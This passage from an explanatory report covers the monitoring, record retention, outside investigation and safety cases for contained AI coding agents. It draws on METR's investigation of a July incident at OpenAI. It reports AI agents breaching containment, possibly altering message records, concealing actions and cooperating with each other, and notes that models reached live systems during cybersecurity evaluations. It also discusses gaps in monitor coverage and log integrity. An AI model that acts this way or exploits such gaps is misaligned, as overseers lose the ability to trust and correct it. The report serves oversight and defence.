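The six agencies advise operators to monitor user prompts, tool calls, internal reasoning and changes to memory. For the coding agent, these records include customers' names and complaints. They also show which employee gave each instruction, when, and how often the agent corrected that employee's code, so a manager could use a log meant for containment to rank staff.

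The company can reduce this risk by replacing names with pseudonyms before the monitor reads the entries. The monitor can apply most rules without identifying `m.ito`, as long as the entries show that the same person made all the requests. A reviewer who needs the name can request it the same way as separately stored content, and the log should record that access too. Employees should know what the company records and who may read it.

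If the monitor uses an outside provider's model, sending it the session creates another copy of the data. A company that strips addresses from tickets before the agent reads them should also strip them from the session before sending it to the monitor. A smaller monitoring model on the company's own servers avoids the transfer but may be less accurate.

### Searching old records again

When the company learns of a new kind of failure, it can write a rule to detect it and run the rule over the stored log. After the July incident, for example, OpenAI improved its monitor using what it had learned and applied it to records from earlier training. It found that related behavior had become more frequent during a run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident.

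It is important to search all the records when unwanted actions are rare. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found six in which its models had reached the live systems of three organizations. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

A search in September can find an action from July only if the July records still exist. The legal minimum for keeping logs is therefore a poor guide to how long they are useful, and the company should also consider how long its past problems went unnoticed. If it keeps the text of requests for 30 days but the log entries for a year, a late search will find the burst of ticket closures but not the comment that caused it. Keeping all the text for a year would expose more personal data, so a reasonable compromise is to keep it longer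 only for risky operations and sessions the monitor flagged. Once an investigation begins, someone must suspend automatic deletion for the period it covers.

### What an outside investigator needs

Companies have reasons to understate their own failures, so outsiders may want an independent account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an early example. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' conduct in the July incident.

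A month earlier, METR had published a post describing how such investigations could work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its access in August shows where good records would have helped.

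| What an investigator needs | What METR had | What the software company can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant records | About 1,300 transcripts and a large set of messages, supplied on request | Read access to the whole log for the period |
| The time of each action | Only approximate start and end times for each transcript | A time and trace identifier in every entry |
| A check for missing records | Two sets of records to compare | Logs from the gateway and the receiving services |
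| The model and its environment | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted | A copy of the sandbox and the exact model version |
| People who know the system | Conversations with nine researchers | A list of who built, ran and stopped the agent |

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set. METR then significantly expanded and revised its report. An investigator who receives only records that match a company's idea of the problem is likely to confirm that idea.

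To estimate what was still missing, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity in the message records. This is the reconciliation described earlier, done by an outsider after the event. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the message records but couldn't rule it out. If independent witnesses had held log heads, METR could have given a firmer answer about the entries those heads covered.

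There were so many records that METR had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had presented events misleadingly. An investigator could reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer and by hiding a few known incidents among the records to see whether the analysis finds them.

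OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation between agents, and the role of the test. OpenAI set the dates. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and how well OpenAI carried out its investigation and repairs. The report is therefore valuable evidence of how the agents behaved, but it can't establish whether the containment or the monitoring was adequate.

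METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings but admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

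The software company would find it harder to grant the same access, because its coding agent's log concerns real customers, whereas METR's transcripts came from evaluations. The company could let investigators read the log on its premises, with names replaced by pseudonyms, and reveal a name only when a finding depends on it.

### Audits and safety cases

An investigation begins after something has gone wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends regular third-party reviews of highly privileged systems, and audits that combine human review with automated log analysis. An auditor who receives only a list of controls still has to work out why those controls should be enough.

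A safety case supplies that reasoning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. For the coding agent, the part of the case that concerns containment and monitoring might rest on these claims:

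| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach the outside only through the gateway | Results of the route tests | One message at the test host |
| The monitor covers every agent | Daily comparison with the lists of running agents | An agent missing from the inventory |
| The monitor flags mass changes within five minutes | Replayed incidents and new test cases | A test case that it misses or flags late |
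| Staff can stop any agent within 15 minutes of its first unwanted request | Times from drills, including manual stops | A drill that takes longer |

The company needs to justify the 15-minute figure separately, because at six requests a minute it is accepting 90 wrong closures. That may be tolerable for tickets that staff can reopen, but not for payments or deletions, so an agent with those permissions needs a lower rate limit, prior approval or a separate case.

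The case also has to include the conditions under which it stops being valid. If the company gives the agent a new tool server or raises its request rate to one per second, the old drill times were measured on a different system. At the higher rate, the agent could make 900 requests in the same 15 minutes, as many as the failed stop allowed before.
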